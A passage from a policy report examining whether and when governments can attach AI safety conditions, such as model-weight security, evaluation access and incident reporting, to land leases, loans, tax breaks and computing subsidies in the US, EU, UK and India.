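Paducah is a little further along. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) names Brookfield, an investment firm, as developer of a 1.8-gigawatt campus and the utility NextEra as builder of the gas plants and batteries that will supply it. The department expects construction to finish in 2031, more than three years after Biden's target for full operation. Biden's sites might have been just as late, so the delay is weak evidence about the effect of removing his conditions.

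According to the announcement, the project will have more generation and storage than it needs so that surplus power can go to the regional grid, consistent with what the administration calls its Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Kentucky's utility regulator must still approve the power agreement. Officials have asked for protection against higher electricity bills first, probably because voters can already see that harm.

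Progress elsewhere is uneven. In March 2026 the Department of Energy announced a similar project at a former uranium plant in Portsmouth, Ohio, which was not among its four chosen sites, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). In an undated notice on the Oak Ridge request, the department announced a temporary pause on all its AI land offers for an internal review. The Defense Department also began offering land in October 2025, when the Air Force offered about 3,100 acres on five bases.

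Neither Amentum nor Brookfield develops frontier models. They will presumably rent computing capacity to companies that do, but the announcements don't name them. An agreement on model evaluation would therefore have little effect if only the leaseholder signed it. The lease would have to require Amentum to put the same term into its contracts with customers, much as federal agencies must pass legal requirements on to grant recipients. By contrast, the leaseholder would be the right party, at least in part, to take on a duty to protect model weights from intruders, because it controls the building, its guards and some of its network.

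### Loans, tax relief and public computing

Other governments have been more generous than the US government has been as a landlord, but few have attached conditions about the safety of AI models. The amounts below are not directly comparable, because some are whole budgets and others are the benefit to one project.

| Program | Instrument | Amount | Stage reached | Terms on AI safety or security |
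|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14141 | Federal land at market rent | No public money | Revoked July 2025 with no known lease | Security for model weights; agreement on model evaluation |
| Savannah River | Federal land at market rent | No direct public money | Lease talks with Amentum from July 2026 | Foreign-ownership checks; no model terms in summaries of the request |
| Paducah | Federal land | More than $100 billion, all private | Developer chosen July 2026 | None in the announcement |
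| US power and grid loans | Loans and guarantees to power companies | $1.6 billion for transmission lines; $1 billion for a reactor restart | Agreed in late 2025 | None; AI companies are not the borrowers |
| US immediate deduction | Tax relief | About $260 million per $10 billion of servers | Permanent since July 2025 | None |
| EU AI gigafactories | Public co-investment | €20 billion planned | Law changed January 2026 to allow funding | The AI Act applies with or without a subsidy |
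| UK AI growth zones | Planning help, grid access, cheaper power | Up to £24 off each megawatt-hour | Zones named from 2025 | None among the main selection criteria |
| UK public computing | State-funded supercomputers | £225 million for the largest in use | Running since July 2025 | Priority for the AI Security Institute |
| IndiaAI Mission | Subsidized use of AI chips | About $1.25 billion for the whole mission | About 38,000 chips by late 2025 | Small separate fund for safety research |

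#### Power companies as borrowers

The Energy Department's lending helps AI developers indirectly. In October 2025 the department guaranteed $1.6 billion of debt for American Electric Power, a utility, to rebuild about 5,000 miles of transmission lines. In November it lent Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy for 20 years. The proposed loans for reactor parts are also partly for data centers.

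These loans carry conditions. Congress requires a utility that borrows under the program used for the transmission lines to pass the financial benefit on to its customers. But Microsoft signed no agreement with the lender. The department could require a borrower to sell power only to data centers that meet a security standard, but the borrower might then lose its best customer to a utility with private financing. The condition would also affect only one of a developer's many sources of power.

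#### A tax break with no award

The largest American subsidy for AI data centers may be a general tax break for business equipment. A July 2025 law permanently lets businesses deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they start using it. Servers and cooling equipment qualify, but ordinary buildings do not.

A company that buys $10 billion of servers and pays the 21 percent federal corporate rate saves $2.1 billion in tax in the first year through the immediate deduction. Under the ordinary schedule it would save the same total over six tax years, starting with $420 million. If the company discounts later savings at 8 percent a year, the savings under the ordinary schedule are worth about $1.84 billion today, so the immediate deduction is worth about $260 million more. That is 2.6 percent of the price of the servers, on top of any other tax breaks the company receives.

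Congress could have limited the deduction to data centers that met a security standard. The previous version was shrinking each year and due to expire after 2026, and companies badly wanted Congress to renew it. Congress made the deduction permanent, so it will not have another expiration at which to add conditions.

States also compete for data centers with sales tax exemptions. Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, normally requires at least $150 million of investment and 50 well-paid jobs. These terms suit an ordinary factory better than an AI campus. The Paducah project is expected to create 600 permanent jobs from more than $100 billion of investment, or about one job for every $167 million.

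#### Europe, Britain and India

In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €20 billion for up to five AI gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Companies and governments responded with 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries. In January 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, amended the rules of the EU's supercomputing program to let it fund gigafactories. The EU may pay up to 17 percent of the capital cost of the computing equipment, and the countries involved must at least match its share. A gigafactory with €4 billion of equipment could thus receive €680 million from the EU and at least €1.36 billion in public money overall, about a third of the equipment's cost.

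The EU has less need than the United States to include model safety requirements in these contracts. Its AI Act requires developers who offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, wherever they were trained. A contract could still add duties for the gigafactory's operator, because the Act's duties fall on the model's developer, who may only be renting the facility. The operator would be easier to bind through the subsidy than the developer.

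Britain offers private developers AI growth zones, where the government helps with planning permission and grid connections. It generally looked for sites that could have at least 500 megawatts of power by 2030. In November 2025 it added electricity discounts in areas with spare generation. From April 2027, these will be worth up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland and £14 in northeast England. A 500-megawatt data center running constantly in the northeast would save about £61 million a year. Because the discount continues for as long as the policy does, the government could withhold it from an operating data center, much as the US government can withhold Medicare payments from a hospital. It has not used the discount to ask for security or evaluation terms.

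The government also pays for its own AI supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million and has 5,448 advanced chips. Public bodies decide who may use it and for what, so the government doesn't need a company to agree to conditions. It gave priority access to its AI Security Institute, the British counterpart of the American office in Biden's order. This access directly supports safety research, but the institute still depends on voluntary agreements to test models that companies train on their own hardware.

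India subsidizes the use of AI infrastructure instead of its construction. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, private providers supply the chips and the government pays up to 40 percent of the cost for approved startups, researchers and public bodies. The subsidized price in 2025 was about ₹65 per chip-hour. A startup using 1,000 chips continuously for 30 days would pay about ₹47 million, or $530,000, and the government would pay about ₹31 million if it covered the full 40 percent. The mission's stated priorities for model builders were Indian languages and Indian data.

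The cabinet gave about 44 percent of the mission's ₹103.7 billion budget to computing. "Safe and trusted AI", which funds research on subjects such as bias and deepfake detection, received ₹205 million, or about 0.2 percent. By comparison, the American genome project eventually set aside 5 percent for its ethics program.

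## When safety requirements can still bind in AI

Governments that have supported AI with land, cheap power and tax relief have asked for little on model safety in return. How much that matters depends on how long each decision lasts. Officials who leave security requirements out of a 50-year lease may wait decades for another chance to add them. If they leave them out of a chip subsidy, they can try again within a few years, when the company will want more chips.

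### How long the early choices last

Land and power commitments last longest. NNSA was willing to lease land at Savannah River for up to 50 years, and Microsoft agreed to buy power from Three Mile Island for 20 years. Few safety requirements depend on where the electricity comes from, but the country where the machines are located determines whose laws apply to them. *AI chips*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

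A data center's shell has an accounting life of about 20 years, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *AI's Reported Profits Rest on an Accounting Guess* (2026). An owner who later wants separate networks or better-protected machine rooms has to rebuild around running equipment.

The chips inside have much shorter lives, though estimates vary. Owners wrote off steel mills and rail tracks over 40 to 45 years, while the big cloud companies write off AI chips over five or six, according to Fortune (2026). Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts their useful life at one to three years, because newer chips soon outclass them and heavy use wears them out. Nvidia, the largest maker, says its customers have good evidence for four to six years, according to the National Law Review. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers, while Meta lengthened its own from four years to five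 and a half. Accounting schedules are weak evidence of when a company will stop using a chip, since older chips can still do less demanding work.

Contracts between suppliers and AI developers also run for years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A new security duty may require both the cloud company and the developer to act, and each can ask the other to pay. The company using a data center can also change. Elon Musk's xAI built the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, then agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic, along with part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year. If xAI had accepted a duty to let officials test the models it trained there, that duty would not have bound Anthropic unless the lease passed it on.

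Models have the shortest commercial lives, because developers usually replace their best ones within a year. Each release gives the government another chance to ask for conditions. Models with published weights are the exception, since anyone can keep a copy. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that the best open-weight model in October 2026 matched the hacking skills the best closed models had shown six or seven months earlier. A safeguard applied only to closed models may therefore restrict access to a given skill for about half a year.

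### The last cheap moment for each requirement

The table applies these lifetimes to four kinds of requirement, with site security split in two because its parts age very differently. The entries are rough judgments.

| Requirement | Last cheap moment | If officials miss it | Next opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site security: layout, machine rooms, separate networks | Before construction | Rebuilding around running equipment | Next building or major refit |
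| Site security: staff checks, monitoring, access rules | When landlord and tenant sign | Reopening a contract, at moderate cost | Contract renewal or change of tenant |
| Hardware features, such as a chip that can prove what software it is running | Before the chipmaker fixes the design; for a buyer, before the order | Replacing the chips | Next generation of chips |
| Evaluation access | Before a model's release | Testing a model that people already use | Next model |
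| Incident reporting | Any time | Earlier incidents may stay unknown | Any time |

Requirements for hardware features are the hardest to time. A government can demand a feature from a cloud company only if some chipmaker has already built it, and the chipmaker may receive no subsidy. Officials in the electronic records program dealt with a similar problem by letting hospitals claim money only for certified software. Governments could do the same with chips, but they would have to announce the standard years before it applied so that manufacturers could design to it.

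Incident reporting is cheap to add because it needs only people and paperwork. But C in the bargaining model includes more than engineering costs, and a company may resist because a report could embarrass it or help someone suing it. The main burden of evaluation access is delay. If a model earns most of its money in its first six months, a 30-day delay could cost the developer about a sixth of that income. Letting outsiders test the model during the developer's own final checks would cost much less.

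### How much of the world's capacity is new

The stock of AI chips is growing so quickly that most of it is always recent. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This growth weakens the main reason to think that governments have missed their chance to set safety requirements, which is the amount already built.

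If the total stock grows at the same rate, 2.5-fold a year, then a year ago it was 1/2.5, or 40 percent, of today's stock, so 60 percent is under a year old. Two years ago it was 1/2.5², or 16 percent, so 84 percent is under two years old. The assumption is reasonable because Epoch AI estimates that total capacity grew 2.6-fold over a recent year, which makes 62 percent of it under a year old, and that the stock tripled in 2025.

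If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, a condition on every AI chip delivered from January 2027 would cover 60 percent of the world's computing power a year later and 84 percent after two years. The dispute over chip lifetimes hardly matters at that rate, because only about 6 percent of the stock would be more than three years old.

Growth could slow, however. According to Epoch AI, spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and the leading developers can't keep quadrupling their computing power for long unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. If sales stopped growing altogether, companies would still add 60 units of computing power each year for every 100 in use today. Conditions on new chips would cover half of the stock after 20 months and 64 percent after three years, ignoring chips that owners retire. That is slower than if sales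 kept growing, but still useful and far quicker than replacing power stations or railways.

The event that triggers the condition can matter as much as the growth rate. Suppose officials apply the January 2027 rule to data centers on which construction starts after that date, and each takes 18 months to build. The rule would cover nothing until July 2028 and at most 60 percent by July 2029, because companies would keep putting new chips into older buildings. A rule triggered by chip delivery would reach the same share 18 months earlier. Conditions on the buildings have to wait, because companies have already chosen the sites for much of the capacity they will open in the next two years.

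Most of the world's computing power is not used to produce the most capable models. The five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the total at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent. The rest runs things like recommendation systems and smaller models. A safety condition can therefore exempt much of the world's computing power if it reaches the right companies. Five cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of global AI computing power in late 2025, according to Epoch AI, so officials would have few parties to negotiate with.

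The larger problem is that these percentages hold only if the condition applies to every buyer. If it applies only to companies that accept public support on those terms, and they buy a fifth of the new chips, it covers 12 percent of the stock after a year and 17 percent after two.

### Public help beside private spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, planned to invest up to $828 billion in 2026, mostly from their own funds or borrowing. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts Amazon's plans at $220 billion and Microsoft's at about $170 billion. Alphabet could spend as much as $205 billion, Meta $145 billion and SpaceX $88 billion. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI.

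Federal tax relief is the largest public contribution. *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026), by ITEP, a think tank that favors higher corporate taxes, reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta received $68.2 billion in tax breaks for 2025. That is about 9 percent of what the four companies expected to invest in 2026, but the total includes every federal income tax break, whatever its purpose.

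Senator Mark Warner has proposed a narrower measure, which would deny the immediate deduction for equipment to companies that control AI data centers. *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* (Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, Tax Foundation) estimates that this would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. That is about $3 billion a year, less than half of 1 percent of $828 billion. A company would give up something to keep the deduction, but not very much.

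States may have more to bargain with than the federal government. Losing a state's sales tax exemption could add 7 percent or more to a data center's costs, according to TechRadar's *A torrent of states are repealing data center tax exemptions*. On $10 billion of servers, 7 percent is $700 million, compared with roughly $260 million for the federal deduction. The company would also benefit from the exemption again each time it replaces its chips, so the state would have a new chance to set terms every few years.

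These exemptions have become far more expensive than legislators expected. Bloomberg Government reports that Virginia's cost $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025, about 16 times the early projections, and that Texas gave up more than $1 billion after forecasting $130 million. Georgia now expects to lose $2.5 billion in fiscal 2026, according to AutoInformed. The full cost is unknown because 14 states don't disclose their losses, according to a study by the watchdog group Good Jobs First cited by News From The States.

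Several states have responded by reconsidering their exemptions. Ohio stopped offering its exemption in mid-2026, Illinois and Arizona paused theirs, and Virginia's legislature ended its regular session without a budget because of a dispute over the state's exemption. A state that brings one back could require incident reporting or a security audit in return. But the debate so far has been about lost revenue, and state terms are easier to avoid than a federal rule because a company can build in another state.

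A state's bargaining power depends on whether it can withdraw these exemptions and how much losing them would hurt the company. The National Taxpayers Union objects to calling them subsidies. It argues that states rarely charge sales tax on business equipment, so exempting servers is ordinary tax treatment and ending the exemption singles out one industry. This is a fair point about tax policy, but it has little bearing on bargaining power.

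The companies may also come to need more outside money. Four of the five, all but Microsoft, spent more on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion in value on October 30, partly because of worries about this spending. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had projected that the largest buyers' combined investment would overtake their operating cash flow at about this time.

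As with the banks in 2009, public money is worth only what it saves a company compared with private money. That saving could become very large if investors lost confidence in AI. But a government rescuing an AI company in a downturn would be in a hurry to keep it in business, and Commerce's treatment of Intel suggests that officials in that position drop conditions as well as add them.

### When cheaper computing makes AI less safe

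Subsidies can affect safety even without conditions, because they change how developers spend their money. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this as a race to develop an AI system, in which each company buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. The more a company's system outperforms the others, the more likely it is to win. In the main version of the model, any of the companies can cause a disaster that hurts everyone.

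The model has two equations for each company:

performance = B × (computing power spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (computing power spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

The exponents α and β measure how well each kind of spending pays off, and A and B are constants. The most important number is θ (theta), which measures how much harder it is to make a system safe as it becomes more capable. The safety score is the odds of avoiding disaster, so a score of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90 percent chance.

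Suppose two identical companies each have a safety score of 9, which gives an 81 percent chance that neither causes a disaster. If α and β are both 0.5, using four times the computing power doubles the result. If a subsidy then makes computing power cheap enough for both companies to use four times as much on performance and on safety, performance doubles. The extra safety work alone would double the safety score to 18, but the better performance divides that by 2^θ.

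| θ | Safety score after the subsidy | Chance that neither company causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.7 | 86 percent, up from 81 |
| 1 | 9 | 81 percent, unchanged |
| 2 | 4.5 | 67 percent, down from 81 |

Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing lowers safety whenever θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 here. Nobody knows the real value of θ for advanced AI, and until someone measures it, we can't use the model to tell whether current subsidies help or harm safety.

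If only one company is subsidized, a modest discount lowers safety at first, for the same reason as before, unless θ is low. A very large discount raises safety, because competitors can no longer keep up and the favored company can afford to spend on safety. That increase depends on the company caring only about winning. If it also wants advanced AI sooner for its own sake, it may use its advantage to move faster instead.

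The model supports favoring the most careful company only in some cases. When disaster can come only from the winner, and one company believes safety is far harder to achieve than its rival does, subsidizing that company is better than subsidizing the rival. When their beliefs differ only slightly, the subsidy can backfire by making the rival spend less effort on safety to catch up.

These results are patterns found by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of numbers, and they have not been proved. The model also attaches no conditions to the subsidy, so companies spend the discount however they like. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that offer cheaper computing in exchange for a commitment to a level of safety. Existing computing subsidy programs, such as India's, could try such contracts without waiting for the theory. India's discount of up to 40 percent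 is close to the half-price subsidy in several of the model's examples, although its recipients are mostly far from the frontier.

### When weak safety rules backfire

A badly placed condition can also reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a second company that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The two share the revenue. The regulator can set a minimum safety level for the developer's system, the adapted product, or both.

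In the simplest version of the model, the product earns 2 for each unit of safety because customers value it, and the two companies split this revenue evenly. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no rule, each adds 0.5, the product reaches a safety level of 1, and each company makes a profit of 0.75.

Suppose a regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.9, and puts that duty only on the company that adapts the developer's AI. The developer knows its partner must reach 0.9 regardless, so it stops spending on safety. The adapting company does all the safety work, barely makes a profit, and stops at 0.9.

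| Rule | Safety added by the developer | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Adapting company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Product must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Developer must reach 0.6, product must reach 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The last row is more hopeful. When both companies face minimums, the product is safer than with no rule and each company earns more. Both would have liked to invest more, but neither could rely on the other to do its share. The rule requires both to contribute, and Laufer and colleagues call this a commitment device.

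The numbers are chosen to show the effect clearly, and it does not appear in the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026). In that model, several companies compete to sell products based on one developer's system, and a minimum safety level raises investment wherever the regulator sets it. Without a minimum, the developer tends to invest too little, because part of the benefit goes to its customers. However, strict rules cut profits and could drive the developer out of the market. The model covers everyday errors, such as bad advice from a chatbot, but not catastrophic risks.

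Neither model has been compared with data on real companies, so the backfiring effect is only a possibility to guard against. It is most relevant to conditions on public money, which bind whoever receives it. A startup that uses subsidized chips to adapt another company's model is in the position of the adapting company in the table. If a government sets terms only for the startup, the original model's developer is free to do less on safety.

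### AI Now's proposal

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, has made the most detailed American proposal for conditions on AI support. Its *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* calls on Congress to first repeal the industry's tax breaks and subsidies. Any remaining support, including loans, quick permits and tax relief, would carry binding conditions.

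Its proposals for enforcement are the most useful part. If a company broke a condition, it would automatically have to repay money in proportion to the breach. Officials would check compliance using independent records, such as unemployment insurance data for job promises and audited utility bills for power costs, instead of the company's own statements. Repeated breaches would end the support, require repayment with interest and bar the company from future help.

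In the bargaining model, an automatic penalty raises p, the chance that the government will act, because officials no longer have to decide whether to punish a company they want to succeed. A proportional penalty also helps, because it rarely puts the whole grant at stake. The AI Now Institute cites the CHIPS Act's clawback for research with certain foreign entities as a precedent.

The proposed conditions cover electricity bills, renewable power, labor, stock buybacks, executive pay and public reporting, but not the safety of AI models. The enforcement system would work better for some safety requirements than for others. An auditor could compare chip purchases with a list of approved models, as officials will do with DNA suppliers, or check whether a developer gave evaluators access by the agreed date. Incident reporting is much harder to check, because often only the company that should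 have reported an incident has a record of it.

The list is also demanding. Recipients could not use gas or nuclear power, accept state or local tax breaks, or pay any senior executive more than $5 million until Congress or regulators had put strong protections in place. Many companies would probably give up the support. That would suit the AI Now Institute, which wants to end most of the support anyway, but a government that used the money to obtain security or evaluation terms would lose those terms when a company withdrew. Companies would be more likely to accept safety terms in a short list.

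### The case against burdening the industry

Opponents of such conditions argue that AI is too important to the economy and national security for the government to slow it down. Lautz and colleagues say that the proposed tax changes would threaten investment and complicate the tax code, but they estimate that Warner's proposal would reduce long-run economic output by less than 0.05 percent. A safety condition that cost companies less than the deduction is worth should do even less harm, as long as companies could predict what it would require, so the fear of hold-up is a stronger argument against vague conditions than against clear ones.

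The security argument is stronger. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader. Those ideas close about a tenth of the remaining gap each month and account for 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. If the leader stops, they contribute less as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

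Rules that slow only the leader can make the world less safe. In Gan's model, a monthly ceiling on risk lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the global chance of one, because it slows the leader late in the process, when the follower can catch up with very capable systems of its own. Several of the model's inputs are assumptions taken from a scenario in which full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, so the direction of the effect deserves more attention than its size.

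This objection applies to requirements that delay development, and the four kinds discussed here differ a lot in how much delay they cause. Incident reporting takes almost no time. Site security may even help the leader, because in Gan's model the follower takes longer to catch up when fewer ideas reach it. Guarding model weights would keep only some ideas from the follower, because researchers also publish papers and change jobs.

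Gan mainly models a pause agreed between two rivals, and the results give a reason to add some requirements early. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that cheats could reach the frozen frontier. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to under six after two years. Each side therefore needs more monitoring to deter cheating, and after 18.9 months in the central case, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last 31.8 months, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement never works.

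Inspectors would find it far easier to count and check chips in buildings whose owners had kept records and agreed to inspection from the start. A government could want the option to inspect without favoring a pause. It could ask for the records now, while most of the chips that would matter are still on order.

### Levers that need no subsidy

Companies that can refuse public money still need permission to sell their products. The table compares conditions on public support with three ways of binding AI developers that involve no payment.

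| Lever | Who it reaches | What a company loses by refusing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on a loan or lease | Recipients | Cheaper money, or faster access to a site | The company can go elsewhere |
| Condition on the federal deduction | Nearly every buyer of servers in the United States | About 2.6 percent of the price of the servers | Congress would have to reopen a permanent law |
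| Condition on a state sales tax exemption | Data centers in that state | Perhaps 7 percent of costs | Other states may ask for less |
| Export controls | Developers whose models the government restricts | Sales of the restricted models | Unclear terms |
| White House Accord | Companies that sign | No set penalty | Voluntary |
| Bills in Congress | Developers of the most capable models | Permission to release a model, under some bills | Not yet law |

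The government used the strongest of these powers, export controls, in June 2026. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework that would let officials see top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

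AI companies have much more at stake in their sales than in any subsidy. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $45 billion a year in May, or about $120 million a day. Two days of revenue is nearly as much as the immediate deduction is worth on $10 billion of servers. The withdrawn models brought in only part of that revenue, but the company could not make up for losing them by switching to another lender or landlord.

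In the argument over the Detroit reactor, Justice Douglas expected officials to hesitate to stop a finished product after a company had spent heavily on it, but in this episode they stopped two. A model is easier to suspend than a reactor, since the company can keep selling its older models in the meantime and switch the suspended one back on within minutes. Officials can also act at any time, so in principle it is never too late to impose safety requirements.

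A condition needs to state what the company must do, though, and the government has disclosed very little. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework. A developer that doesn't know what would trigger a withdrawal can't design its system to avoid one. Officials could also use a power this broad for purposes other than safety, and outsiders would find that hard to detect.

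The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, is voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. Amazon and Microsoft, which rent data centers to the leading developers, are not among the six. The Accord may have more force than its wording suggests, because the signatories had seen what happened to Anthropic in June.

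Only a law would bind every developer and survive a change of administration. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for certain unintended harms caused by their models.

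Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. At 2.5-fold annual growth, about three-quarters of the computing power in use by then would have been installed after the law passed. This would matter for hardware features and building layouts, because companies would have ordered most of that equipment before the regulator had written its first rule. Congress could avoid this by putting the basic hardware and site requirements in the statute, with a date after which new purchases must meet them. The delay would not matter for evaluation or incident reporting, which can apply to any model on any chip.
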